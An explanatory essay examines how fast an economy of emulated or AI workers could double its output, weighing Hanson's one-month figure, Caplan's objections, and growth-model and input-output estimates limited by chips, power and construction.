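# Chips, power and construction behind projected doubling times of digital-mind economies

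## What a digital-mind economy is and what its doubling time measures

A digital-mind economy is one in which minds that run as software do most of the work. Some writers picture these workers as emulations, or ems, which are software copies of particular human brains that behave as those people would. Others picture AI systems that can do the same jobs. The difference matters little for growth, because an employer can copy a good worker of either kind instead of waiting for another to grow up.

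An economy's doubling time is how long its physical output takes to double. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, estimates that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that an economy with factory-made workers could double every month or so. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US industrial statistics to estimate a doubling time of roughly a year. Both assume full automation, meaning that machines can do all the mental and physical work that production needs. Whether the doubling time would be closer to a month or a year depends largely on how fast chips, power plants and buildings can multiply.

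### Copying a mind and running it

A digital mind can be stored as a file. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes how an owner of blank hardware can load an existing em into it and get a second worker with the same memories and habits, whose experience diverges from then on. Copying also makes training cheap, because one em can learn the job and the employer can then make as many copies of it as the job requires.

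Those copies can work only while running on hardware. Hanson expects the hardware cost of an em to rise in proportion to its speed, over a range of at least a million times above and below human speed. An em that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would therefore need about a thousand times as many processors as one running at human speed. As AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains, doubling an em's speed doubles the computing power it needs but leaves its memory needs about the same, so storage may become the main expense for very slow ems. Hanson also expects ems to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware, although he assumes a more efficient kind of computer than any now sold.

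Binder's *AI industrial takeoff* (2026) puts the price of a present-day server with eight graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, at about $275,000. The building, cooling, power equipment and networking bring the total to about $425,000, and the server draws about 12 kilowatts. The number of digital workers it could run is much less certain. Binder's central assumption implies more than a hundred, but that number depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power that spans four orders of magnitude. Physical work also requires a robot body, which he prices at $30,000.

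A digital worker does a person's job, but the number of digital workers grows through investment, as a stock of machines does. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call artificial labour "labour-like in production" and "capital-like in accumulation".

### Why adding machines is not enough today

A workshop with ten machinists and ten lathes gains little from an eleventh lathe. Binder notes that extra factories would likewise be useless to today's economy because nobody would be there to staff them, and that people therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Human workers take about two decades to raise and educate, however much is spent on machine tools.

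A standard production function puts numbers on this. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, write output as

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where L is the number of workers, K the value of machines and buildings, and A the level of technology. They fit it to an economy of roughly US size: $20 trillion of output a year, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. If the capital doubles while the workforce stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23%. Doubling the capital again brings the total gain to only 52%, yet there is now four times as much equipment to repair and replace. At some point upkeep absorbs all the investment and growth from this source stops.

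Rich countries have escaped that limit through better technology. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes how innovation since the Industrial Revolution has raised the effectiveness of each worker by about 2% a year, which lets the useful stock of capital rise with it. Because labour is the scarce input, it determines how fast the economy can grow.

### What changes when factories can make workers

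Suppose now that the owner of a firm can buy a digital worker as readily as a lathe. Twice the capital and twice the workers give 2^0.7 × 2^0.3 times the output, which is exactly double. Since both are now things that money buys, one can add them together as a single stock, K, and output becomes proportional to it:

Y = a × K

Economists call this an AK model. The constant a (usually written as a capital A, hence the name) is capital productivity, which is the value that a stock of equipment adds in a year divided by the value of the stock. Trammell and Korinek interpret it as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year.

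The growth rate follows in three steps. If the owners reinvest a share s of output, they add s × a × K of new equipment in a year. A fraction d of the old equipment wears out, which removes d × K. Dividing the difference by K leaves

growth rate = share reinvested × capital productivity − depreciation

K no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the growth rate does not fall as the economy gets bigger. Growth also continues without new inventions. If better technology raises a, growth speeds up.

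An output that grows continuously at rate g rises by a factor of e^(gt) over t years. That factor reaches 2 when gt equals the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by g. The last column of the table applies the growth formula in reverse. It assumes that the owners reinvest everything and that an illustrative 5% of the stock wears out each year.

| Doubling time | Growth rate (continuous, per year) | Output after twelve months, as a multiple of today's | Yearly output needed from each $1 of capital |
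|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.046 (4.6%) | 1.05 | $0.10 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 2 | $0.74 |
| 6 months | 1.39 | 4 | $1.44 |
| 1 month | 8.3 | 4,096 | $8.37 |

The last row is the most demanding, because a dollar's worth of plant would have to produce a dollar's worth of new plant about every six weeks, including the chips, power station and building as well as the machine tools. In Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the US-sized economy has about 29 cents of annual output per dollar of capital, roughly a thirtieth of the required rate. Reinvesting all of that output would double the economy in about three years, not counting the cost of the digital workers. Binder gets a doubling time of one year because his automated economy makes machinery and metal instead of most consumer goods and services, and runs its equipment for more hours a week.

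Cheaper digital labour also raises capital productivity in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. Before depreciation, the growth rate is 1,262 × s × c^−0.7, where s is the share of output reinvested and c is the cost in dollars of each human-equivalent AI. If all output is reinvested, the doubling time is about 21 months when each AI costs $100,000 and about four months when each costs $10,000. Doubling every month requires a cost of about $1,300 per AI.

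These results depend heavily on the shape of the production function, which lets plentiful labour replace machinery without limit. At $10,000 a worker, the mix that maximises growth leaves each worker with only about $4,300 of other equipment, against some $390,000 in the data used to fit the model. That seems too little to run a steelworks, whether the workers are human or digital. The AK model's general conclusion, that the supply of people no longer limits growth, is much safer than any particular value of *a* obtained by extrapolating so far from the data.

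The model requires less automation than the phrase "full automation" might suggest. Trammell and Korinek show that capital can multiply quickly even if producing consumer goods still requires human labour, as long as machines can replace people in making more machines. Binder likewise argues that industrial growth depends on whether AI can do construction, machining and assembly, not on whether it can substitute for doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

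### Minds, computing capacity, physical output and GDP

A claim that an economy "doubles" can refer to the number of running minds, computing capacity, physical output or gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces for final use. These quantities can grow at different rates.

Such measures already give very different doubling times for the AI industry. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimated that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 144% a year, which is a doubling time of about nine months. Computing capacity grew faster over the same period, by about 213% a year, because newer chips do more for each dollar. It doubled about every seven months. Adjusted for quality, the output of AI systems grew by more than 2,000% a year, doubling in under three months, because better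 algorithms get more out of each chip. Korinek and McKelvey caution that their quality adjustment relies on benchmark scores, whose relation to economic value is uncertain.

None of the three is the doubling time of an economy. The AI industry is still small, and it buys its chips, electricity and buildings from a much larger economy that has grown moderately. Once such an industry makes up most of the economy, it can no longer draw on a larger one, and its suppliers have to double their output as well.

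The number of minds is even less informative. By Hanson's rule, a thousand ems at human speed need about as much processing power as a million ems at a thousandth of human speed, so an owner could multiply the population a thousandfold without adding a processor. More efficient software would also raise the count with no new construction. Computing capacity better indicates how much thinking an economy can do, but it leaves out the steel, concrete and power lines.

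Physical output includes tonnes of metal, kilowatt-hours, machines and floor space. Binder prefers this measure because military power, human employment and material abundance depend much more on how much gets built than on what it sells for. However, tonnes and kilowatt-hours cannot be added together without weights. The weights make no difference when every industry grows at the same rate, but otherwise one has to say which output is doubling.

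GDP weights outputs by their prices, which causes problems when prices collapse. One method values every year's output at the prices of a fixed base year. According to a 1995 explanation quoted in a comment on Wentworth's *What do GDP growth curves really mean*, US statisticians abandoned this method because computer prices had fallen so far that estimated growth depended on the arbitrary choice of base year. An economy that makes its own workers would have the same problem with nearly everything it produces.

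The modern method, chain-weighting, updates the prices continually. Growth in real GDP is then the average of the growth rates of all goods, each weighted by its current share of spending. This handles falling prices better, but a good that becomes very cheap can end up with almost no weight just as its production surges.

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, gives an example with two goods. At first only one exists, and its output grows by 2% a year. Automation then raises productivity by 30% a year for fourteen years and makes a new good possible. People already have enough of the old good, so all the extra capacity goes into the new one, which ends up with 66/67 of spending. From then on, output of the old good doubles every year while output of the new good stays constant. Because the old good accounts for only 1/67 of spending, measured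 GDP growth is 1.5% a year, lower than before automation. Without the new good, measured growth would be 100% a year, but people would be worse off.

This resembles Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of industries with slow productivity growth to absorb a rising share of spending. Trammell says his example differs because the slow-growing good is new and the effect can appear even after machines do all production. Jess Riedel, replying to the post, thought it was still basically Baumol's point, and that the effect came from the assumed preferences rather than from automation or novelty. He expected rapid GDP growth after full automation as long as some people kept wanting things without limit. They disagree about how likely the example is, not about its arithmetic.

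In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), Trammell gives about an even chance that real GDP growth never exceeds ten times its current rate, although he thinks machines will probably come to do everything. A forecast of modest GDP growth is therefore compatible with factories and power plants that double every year. Trammell suggests tracking energy consumption, rather than GDP, to measure how fast a civilisation is drawing on its physical resources.

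## Where the one-month doubling figure comes from

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson gives reasons to think that an em economy could double every month, week or even day, then uses the round figure of one month for the rest of the book. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, quotes the passage in a critical review on Econlib.

Hanson bases the figure on a pattern in economic history, a growth model in which firms can manufacture workers, and estimates of how quickly factories can copy their own equipment. These three approaches rest on different evidence and give results ranging from less than two weeks to four years.

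### Past jumps in growth

Hanson divides human history into foraging, farming and industry, and thinks the economy grew at a fairly steady exponential rate in each. In *Economics of the Singularity*, a 2008 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, he puts the doubling time at about 250,000 years for foragers, 900 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. The figure for foragers comes from population growth. The number of humans and their ancestors rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million in two million years. That is between eight and nine doublings, or roughly one every 250,000 years if growth was steady.

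By these figures, farming grew some 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. Hanson argues that a different shortage limited growth in each era. Foragers lacked reliable food sources, farmers lacked good land, and industry lacks skilled workers. A technology that ended the shortage of workers could therefore produce another jump in growth.

Hanson writes that if that jump were as large as the earlier ones, the world economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". The article's own numbers give a longer range, which includes one month but not one week. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months.

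The shorter range may go back to *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which Hanson began in 1998. In the May 2000 version, he fits two curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. One is a sum of four exponentials. The other blends three exponentials, with a parameter for each transition that sets how abruptly the new growth mode takes over from the old.

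| Mode | Doubling time, four exponentials added | Doubling time, three exponentials blended |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size (for comparison) | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed intermediate mode | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Possible next mode | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

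Hanson gets the last row by dividing the industrial doubling time by each of the factors by which doubling times shortened in the past. The blended curve gives such short doubling times partly because, on that curve, today's fifteen-year doubling time is a stage in a slow transition towards 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives nine days and about five and a half weeks, close to the magazine's range.

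Hanson prefers the blended curve, but the two curves fit the data almost equally well, with the same number of adjustable parameters and average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. A reader who accepts the whole method could therefore expect a doubling time of either two weeks or four years. Hanson's statements have also varied. In June 1998 he told a mailing list, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, to expect something between one month and four years. In the abstract of the paper's December 2000 version, he wrote that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. The magazine article was printed with more confident wording than he intended. He later noted that his last draft had "may follow" where the printed text has "I expect".

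He also uses the historical pattern to estimate how long the em era would last. He counts nine doublings of the economy under foraging, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. At one doubling a month, a similar number would take less than a year. On Overcoming Bias he says the new mode would last "a year or so" before something else changes, and in a reply to Caplan he gives the em era a year or two. Two years of monthly doubling would multiply output by about 17 million. To an em running a thousand times faster than a person, those two years would feel like two thousand.

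The method extrapolates total output without assuming anything about hardware, so it would give the same answer if the next era ran on emulations, nanotechnology or something nobody has thought of. It also leaves out any evidence on whether monthly doubling is physically possible, such as how long a power station takes to build. The paper's closest physical example is computer hardware, which Hanson describes as having doubled every one to two years for decades. That is 25 to 50 times slower than a doubling every two weeks.

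### How much weight the pattern can bear

Only two of these transitions involve a human economy. Hanson gets a third by including animal brains, although he concedes that brain size and output are not directly comparable. Two or three cases are too few to show how large such jumps usually are, let alone that another is due. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls the extrapolation a weak clue and defends it by saying there are few others.

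The older data are also partly guesswork. Nobody recorded the output of the ancient world, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred it from population, using an assumed relation between how fast a population grows and how much each person produces. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson's series uses only two population estimates. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* credits Hanson as the first to study output, and not just population, over so long a span, but asks how anyone could know the gross product of 5000 BC. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, an essay on the same debate, had written a highly mathematical paper on the subject. He or she doubted that the equations gave more insight than verbal argument, because the data were so bad.

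Hanson tested his curves by using only the data up to 1900 to predict how much the world economy would grow in the twentieth century. The sum of exponentials predicted a factor of 35, and the blended curve, which he prefers, predicted 22. The actual factor was 37. This is respectable evidence that a growth mode, once under way, can continue for a century, but it doesn't test the prediction of a next jump, because the data up to 1900 already included the industrial transition.

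The blended curve places the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, when world economic growth should have been halfway between the farming rate and the full industrial rate, at about 5.5% a year and rising. Growth averaged about 3% in the 2010s, according to World Bank figures, down from more than 5% in the 1960s. Growth has therefore been moving away from the 6.3-year doubling time on which the forecast of about two weeks depends.

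The slowdown also affects the fifteen-year figure. At 3% a year, an economy takes about 23 years to double. Dividing 23 years by the same factors of 250 and 60 gives a range of about five weeks to four and a half months, so even a one-month doubling time is now slightly too short. The world economy has also doubled about three times since 1960 while its growth rate fell, whereas over the longer record three doublings had generally brought faster growth.

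How much this counts against another jump depends on why growth slowed. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* gives a rival explanation. In the past, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth kept accelerating. From about 1880 richer families began to have fewer children, which broke this loop, and growth has been roughly constant since 1900. AI systems that could do research might restore the loop, because higher output would again mean more minds. If this account is right, the recent slowdown is poor evidence about how fast an economy would grow if it could manufacture its workers.

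Continuous acceleration doesn't support the one-month figure either, because without separate eras and characteristic jumps between them, there is no factor by which to divide fifteen years. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky treats both continuous acceleration and a sequence of distinct modes as compatible with the broad historical record. That record is a reason to take a large increase in growth seriously, but we cannot tell from it whether the doubling time would be a month or a year.

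### A growth model with manufactured workers

Hanson's formal model is more modest. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) he asks what happens to a standard growth model once computers can do human jobs. Output depends on labour L, ordinary computers M, all other capital K and the general level of technology A. With the values he chooses for his main example, the formula is

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

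At first only humans supply the labour. Once computers are cheap enough, firms also buy machine workers, which count towards L as people do. Unlike in the AK model, the exponents add up to less than one (0.77), so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Hanson chose diminishing returns to keep growth steady and his estimates conservative.

He then assumes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, that general technology improves by 1% a year, and that computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of about 34.7% a year. If investors' required rate of return stays constant, the growth rates are

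before machine workers: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

after machine workers: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

Before the change, labour's exponent of 0.25 multiplies slow population growth. Afterwards it is added to the exponent for computers and multiplies the rapid fall in their price. The denominator also shrinks, because investors can now buy more labour as output grows. Together, these effects cut the doubling time from 16 years to 18 months.

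A growth rate of 0.45 a year is a tenfold acceleration, but monthly doubling requires 8.3 a year, about 18 times as much. Hanson gets closer by raising all the exponents by a fifth, which cuts the doubling time to just under six months, but that growth rate is still less than a fifth of what monthly doubling requires. Other changes lengthen the doubling time. For example, it is 27 months if there remains a small set of jobs that only humans can do, with an exponent of 0.05.

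Falling computer prices account for nearly all of the 45%. If they stopped falling, the second formula would give 1% ÷ 0.23, or 4.3%, which is no faster than growth before machine workers arrived. Sustaining 45% growth in this model therefore requires both manufactured workers and hardware that keeps halving in price every two years, however much of it the economy buys. Growth in the AK model doesn't depend on falling hardware prices, because that model has no diminishing returns for them to offset.

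Hanson also tries a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, reducing the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Reducing it to 0.24 leaves no steady growth rate, and growth accelerates without end. He presents this as a sign that his main estimates are conservative. It could equally be a reason to distrust that version, since automating about a twenty-fifth of labour's contribution seems unlikely to cause explosive growth.

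The other hardware assumptions favor fast growth. New capital of every kind starts producing as soon as investors pay for it, and it never wears out. Power stations, buildings and chip factories are all part of K, which investors can expand at a constant price, and the model sets no separate limit on energy or raw materials. With realistic construction times and depreciation, the same model would give a doubling time longer than 18 months.

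Hanson gives a similar breakdown in his 2008 magazine article. He suggests that producing workers as fast as firms need them could "easily double or quadruple growth rates", which would cut the doubling time from fifteen years to between four and seven and a half. He attributes the rest of the speedup to falling computer prices and faster innovation. In his later post on Overcoming Bias, factory-made labour alone is enough to double the economy every month or so. The difference comes from his estimate of how fast factories can reproduce.

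### Machines that copy themselves

In that later post, Hanson claims that factories can already double physical capital in "a few weeks to a few months", and that only the shortage of workers stops the whole economy from doing the same. In the AK model, this means very high capital productivity.

*The Age of Em* supports this with the example of 3D printers. Some can make about half of their own components in three days of constant use. Hanson reasons that a printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took equally long, or in 33 days if it took ten times as long. He concludes that present manufacturing technology could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months.

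The three days was measured, but the time for the other half was assumed. That assumption matters a great deal because a plastic printer cannot print parts such as its motors and electronics. To make those, an economy needs mines, smelters and chip factories, and it has to double these too. The calculation also leaves out the time to produce the plastic, generate the electricity and put up a building for the new printer. If a printer can copy itself in five weeks when somebody delivers the difficult parts, then printing would not be the slow step, but we still don't know how long the slowest step would take.

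Larger pieces of industry seem to take longer to double. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) gives one to three months for printers weighing a few hundred kilograms, but months to a year for a machine shop or industrial park. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates a doubling time of about a year for robots built with current technology and unlimited AI labour.

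This is the only one of Hanson's three grounds that concerns the physical process that would have to happen every month, so it is the most worth testing. It is also the only one that would yield a month without a historical analogy. But the printer example assumes a time for making electronics without examining how they are made, and the chips that ems run on are among the hardest things to manufacture.

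### Caplan's objection and Hanson's reply

In his June 2016 review, Caplan calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He grants that the printer argument has some superficial appeal, but thinks hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent growth anywhere near that fast in practice, and that zoning rules might be enough to do so. He notes that even the most permissive places regulate heavily, especially when a technology threatens those in power, though Hanson could answer that ems would start in whichever country had the most favourable laws. Caplan also expects shortages of natural resources and good locations. And if ems turned out to be bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

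Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that people could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but eventually somebody overcame them. He expects regulation to delay the em economy too, and says his book is mainly about what happens afterwards. He also doubts that every government would keep such rules if dropping them might let a city or nation quickly dominate the world. He thinks Caplan's near-zero probability came from intuition, not from an analysis of growth.

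This is a good answer to the zoning point, which concerns when and where fast growth could begin. It works less well against Caplan's rejoinder, also on Econlib, that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". Farming and industry had centuries to remove obstacles, but an economy that doubled monthly would face new shortages every few weeks and have to resolve each one just as quickly.

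Hanson had described the mechanism himself in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). He explained that production needs many inputs, including land, energy, raw materials, specialised machines and regulatory approval, and that the slowest to improve comes to limit the whole process. Almost free electricity, for example, would at first make little difference because consumers pay mostly for delivery. He also warned that physical processes could set the pace of growth however fast computers became. He concluded that a single technology could bring very fast growth only if it made almost every kind of capital more productive, and he found it hard to see which technology would do so.

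By 2008 he thought human-level machines would qualify. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, whereas farming, mining, energy and construction each account for only a few per cent, so labour is the one input whose abundance could transform the whole economy. But an input that takes a small share of spending today can still become a bottleneck. Energy's share is small because there is enough of it at present, and an economy that doubled its computers every month would also have to double its power supply every month, unless each computer used much less.

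Caplan's position is more extreme than his argument supports. He gives ems a 1% chance of appearing within a century, but calls one in a million a generous probability that they would then cause monthly doubling. He rules out even annual doubling, whatever happens with AI, in a summary of his views on Econlib. He predicts that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree about the monthly figure, though he had not surveyed them. Hanson asked other economists to join in, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. A list of possible obstacles is a good reason to doubt a doubling time of one month, but to rule out one year as well, Caplan would need to show that at least one obstacle must last that long.

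In a comment under the summary, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked which part of the infrastructure could not be doubled within a year, however much technology improved. He suggested that molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule, would remove any such limit. Another commenter thought even monthly doubling was reasonable, because an em needs only hardware, electricity and real estate with a network connection. Neither Caplan nor Hanson estimated in these posts how long it would take to double the supply of any of the three.

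## How fast machines can make more machines

Hanson's 3D printers can keep doubling only as fast as the mines, power stations and factories that supply the parts they cannot make. The relevant measure is therefore the self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

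### Why a fast factory is not enough

Suppose an economy has only two industries. A machine factory with $100 million of equipment makes $200 million of machines a year, using $80 million of steel and electricity. The steelworks and power station that supply it need $2 of equipment for every $1 of yearly output, so they have $160 million worth. The machine factory makes all the equipment for both industries, nothing wears out, and labour is free.

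One could measure the speed of this economy in three ways:

| Measure | Calculation ($ million) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory's sales over its own equipment | 200 ÷ 100 | 2.0 | 4 months |
| Factory's value added over its own equipment | 120 ÷ 100 | 1.2 | 7 months |
| All new machines over all equipment | 200 ÷ 260 | 0.77 | 11 months |

Only the last is right for the economy as a whole. To keep the two industries growing at the same rate, the owners must send $77 million of each year's $200 million of new machines to the factory and $123 million to the steelworks and power station. If they kept all the machines in the factory, it would soon run short of steel.

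Making the factory faster doesn't help much. If engineers doubled its speed, so that it needed only $50 million of equipment for the same output, the growth rate would rise from 0.77 to 0.95. Even if the factory needed no equipment, the economy would take between six and seven months to double, because the steelworks and power station would still have to multiply. They would also limit growth in an economy with a printer that copies itself in a week.

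### Estimates from factories and robots

In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought use two methods to tentatively estimate a doubling time of about a year for robots.

For the first estimate, they compare the value that US manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its equipment and buildings. They put value added in 2022 at $2.6 trillion and capital at $5.4 trillion, and infer a doubling time of about two years. Their note misprints both sums as billions and gives the doubling time as value added divided by capital, although their worked examples correctly divide capital by value added. With the unit corrected, the first figure is close to the $2.68 trillion for 2022 in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series for manufacturing.

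The factories would take two years to make another $5.4 trillion of capital if the new capital stood idle in the meantime. If it starts work at once, growth compounds continuously at about 0.5 a year and the doubling time is 17 months. If a tenth of the stock also wore out each year, the doubling time would be 21 months, so the rounded figure is reasonable.

Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen the doubling time slightly because complex factories often take more than a year to build. Labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and robots will not be free, but Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh these costs. Finally, they suppose that very capable AI managers would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to "1 year or less".

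The last adjustment accounts for most of the speedup and is the least secure. It comes from studies of how far the best workers and firms outperform the average, which suggest a gain of about two times for workers and three times for firms. But much of that advantage may consist of getting more done per worker, and labour is already cheap in an automated economy. Reproduction speeds up substantially only if better management also gets more out of machines and materials. Binder, who has tried to separate these effects, attributes only about a third of the gap between average and excellent plants to things that AI could fix, or roughly 12% more output in a typical manufacturing industry. He treats half of that as labour saving.

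Davidson and Hadshar give less weight to the second estimate, which is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. Manual workers in the US earn about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and as well as very good human workers, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in about five months.

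They think five months is too short because today's robot prices reflect production in existing factories, and continued doubling would require new ones. A manufacturer that now spreads the cost of a factory over ten years would have to recover it within one year if everything doubled yearly, so the factory cost per robot would be ten times as high. Building factories very quickly would also cost more. With a doubling time of two years, the factory cost per robot would be only five times as high, and a robot would earn nearly five times its purchase price in that time. They therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year or less because AI would replace the human planning and engineering now needed to make robots.

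A robot's wage is a poor guide to how fast robots can make more robots. Employers pay $40,000 for a manual worker because they have plenty of equipment and a limited supply of people. Once factories can make robot workers, equipment becomes scarce, and an extra robot with no machine to operate earns very little. Including the cost of new factories corrects part of this error, but the calculation still omits the mines and power stations that supply them.

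Davidson and Hadshar are inconsistent about the doubling time for robots. Their summary of the two methods gives about one year for each, and the main text says the doubling time might be on the order of a year. But the appendix concludes with "a few years", immediately after giving reasons to expect the shorter end of their range. One of those reasons is that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years, though those industries, like today's AI industry, could draw on a much larger economy. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and it is not enough to settle whether the answer is one year or three. They don't expect robots to start out doubling every month in either version.

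### Counting the whole supply chain

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) extends the calculation from manufacturing to every industry. He starts from input-output tables, the official statistics on what each industry buys from every other. Binder recounts that the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. This is encouraging, but full automation would change the economy far more than anything that projection had to account for.

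The government surveys businesses every five years and then takes several more years to compile the tables, so Binder uses those from 2017. He works with 398 industries.

He first writes a recipe for each industry by dividing its purchases from each of the others by its own output. If steelmakers spent $6 on electricity for every $100 of steel they sold, the electricity entry in steel's recipe would be 0.06. These entries cover only goods that production uses up.

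Production also needs goods that last, such as lathes and factory buildings. For each industry, Binder divides the value of its equipment and buildings by its yearly output. He then splits this capital into about 60 types, such as trucks, metalworking machinery and warehouses, and matches each type to the industry that makes it. This produces a capital matrix, which gives the value of each product an industry must own to produce a dollar of output a year. Binder also includes the public roads, water systems and power utilities that private firms rely on, since leaving them out would overstate how fast the economy could reproduce. Including them raises the total stock from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

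The next step allows for wear. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year, and structures lose 2% to 4%. Binder applies a separate rate to each type because an electronics factory full of short-lived machines has to replace a much larger share of its capital each year than a power company does.

It remains to find the growth rate at which every industry makes exactly enough of its product. Output has to cover what other industries use up, what they need to replace worn-out capital, and what they need to expand:

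x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. A gives the inputs each industry uses per unit of output, D gives the replacement needs, B is the capital matrix and g is the growth rate. All output goes back into production, and none goes to households or exports.

Mathematicians call this an eigenvalue problem. Its solution is a mix of industries that can all keep growing by the same percentage each year. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that there is one such mix, and its growth rate is the highest the economy can sustain. In the two-industry example, A holds the 40 cents' worth of steel and electricity in each dollar of machines, D is zero, and B holds the 50 cents of equipment per dollar of machines and the $2 per dollar of steel and electricity. Solving for g gives 0.77, as before.

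### Longer hours, robots and computing

A factory that runs for more hours produces more with the same machines, so less capital has to be reproduced. Binder calculates the factor by which each industry's output would rise if its installed equipment ran for more of the week, and divides the industry's capital needs by that factor. A plant that could make 1.5 times as much with the same equipment, for example, would need only two-thirds as much equipment per dollar of output. He leaves the recipes unchanged, because a tonne of steel needs the same amount of ore whenever it is made.

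His data come mainly from a Census Bureau survey that asks manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency, running around the clock as in wartime but still stopping for maintenance. He also calculates a theoretical maximum in which every plant runs for all 168 hours of every week. The growth rates per year are:

| Costs included | Plants run as now | Emergency utilisation | All 168 hours |
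|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, equipment and buildings | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Plus robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Plus dearer mining and replacement of fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.64 to 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Plus delivery and construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

In the third row, 0.70 is the emergency rate, and 0.64 is the rate if plants ran at full capacity within their existing shifts.

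Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the last two columns. His final range for the growth rate is therefore 0.59 to 0.95 a year, which means the economy would double every nine to 14 months. The faster figure is a limit that no real economy would reach, because equipment has to cool and cutting tools wear out. It also assumes that machines last as long when they never stop as when they run fewer hours. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate at 168 hours a week would be about nine percentage points lower.

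Robots and computing slow growth surprisingly little. Binder assumes that a robot working almost continuously replaces about four full-time employees, each costing $70,000 a year, so replacing each dollar of yearly wages for physical work requires about ten cents' worth of robot bodies. Replacing work of any kind also requires computing, at about five cents of data-centre capital per dollar of yearly wages. He adds robot-making and data centres to the tables as new industries. The inputs for robots are a blend of those for machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, and semiconductors make up about half the capital in data centres.

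At a wage of $30 an hour, such a robot does about $260,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $30,000, it pays for itself in six weeks. An economy whose entire capital stock paid for itself that quickly would double about once a month, which is Hanson's figure. But in the mix of industries that grows fastest, robot-making accounts for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Construction accounts for nearly 20% and machinery for 17%, compared with about 5% and 1% of the US economy today. Even if robots and computing were free, Binder's economy would take ten months to double at emergency utilisation, because everything else the robots work with would still take time to produce.

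This conclusion depends on robots and computing staying cheap. By Binder's own figures, a tenfold increase in their cost would slow growth substantially, although he writes that it would not affect growth significantly. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and each worker needs ten times as much computing, the growth rate at emergency utilisation falls from 0.79 to 0.46, before any allowance for depletion or delays. The doubling time rises from under 11 months to 18. The brain's computing power is so uncertain that a tenfold error is quite possible, though the economy would still grow far faster than today's.

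### Other countries

Binder repeats the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, assuming labour is free and plants run as they do now. He excludes Ireland, where multinational companies report profits earned elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data appear faulty. The other growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, which corresponds to a doubling time of 15 months.

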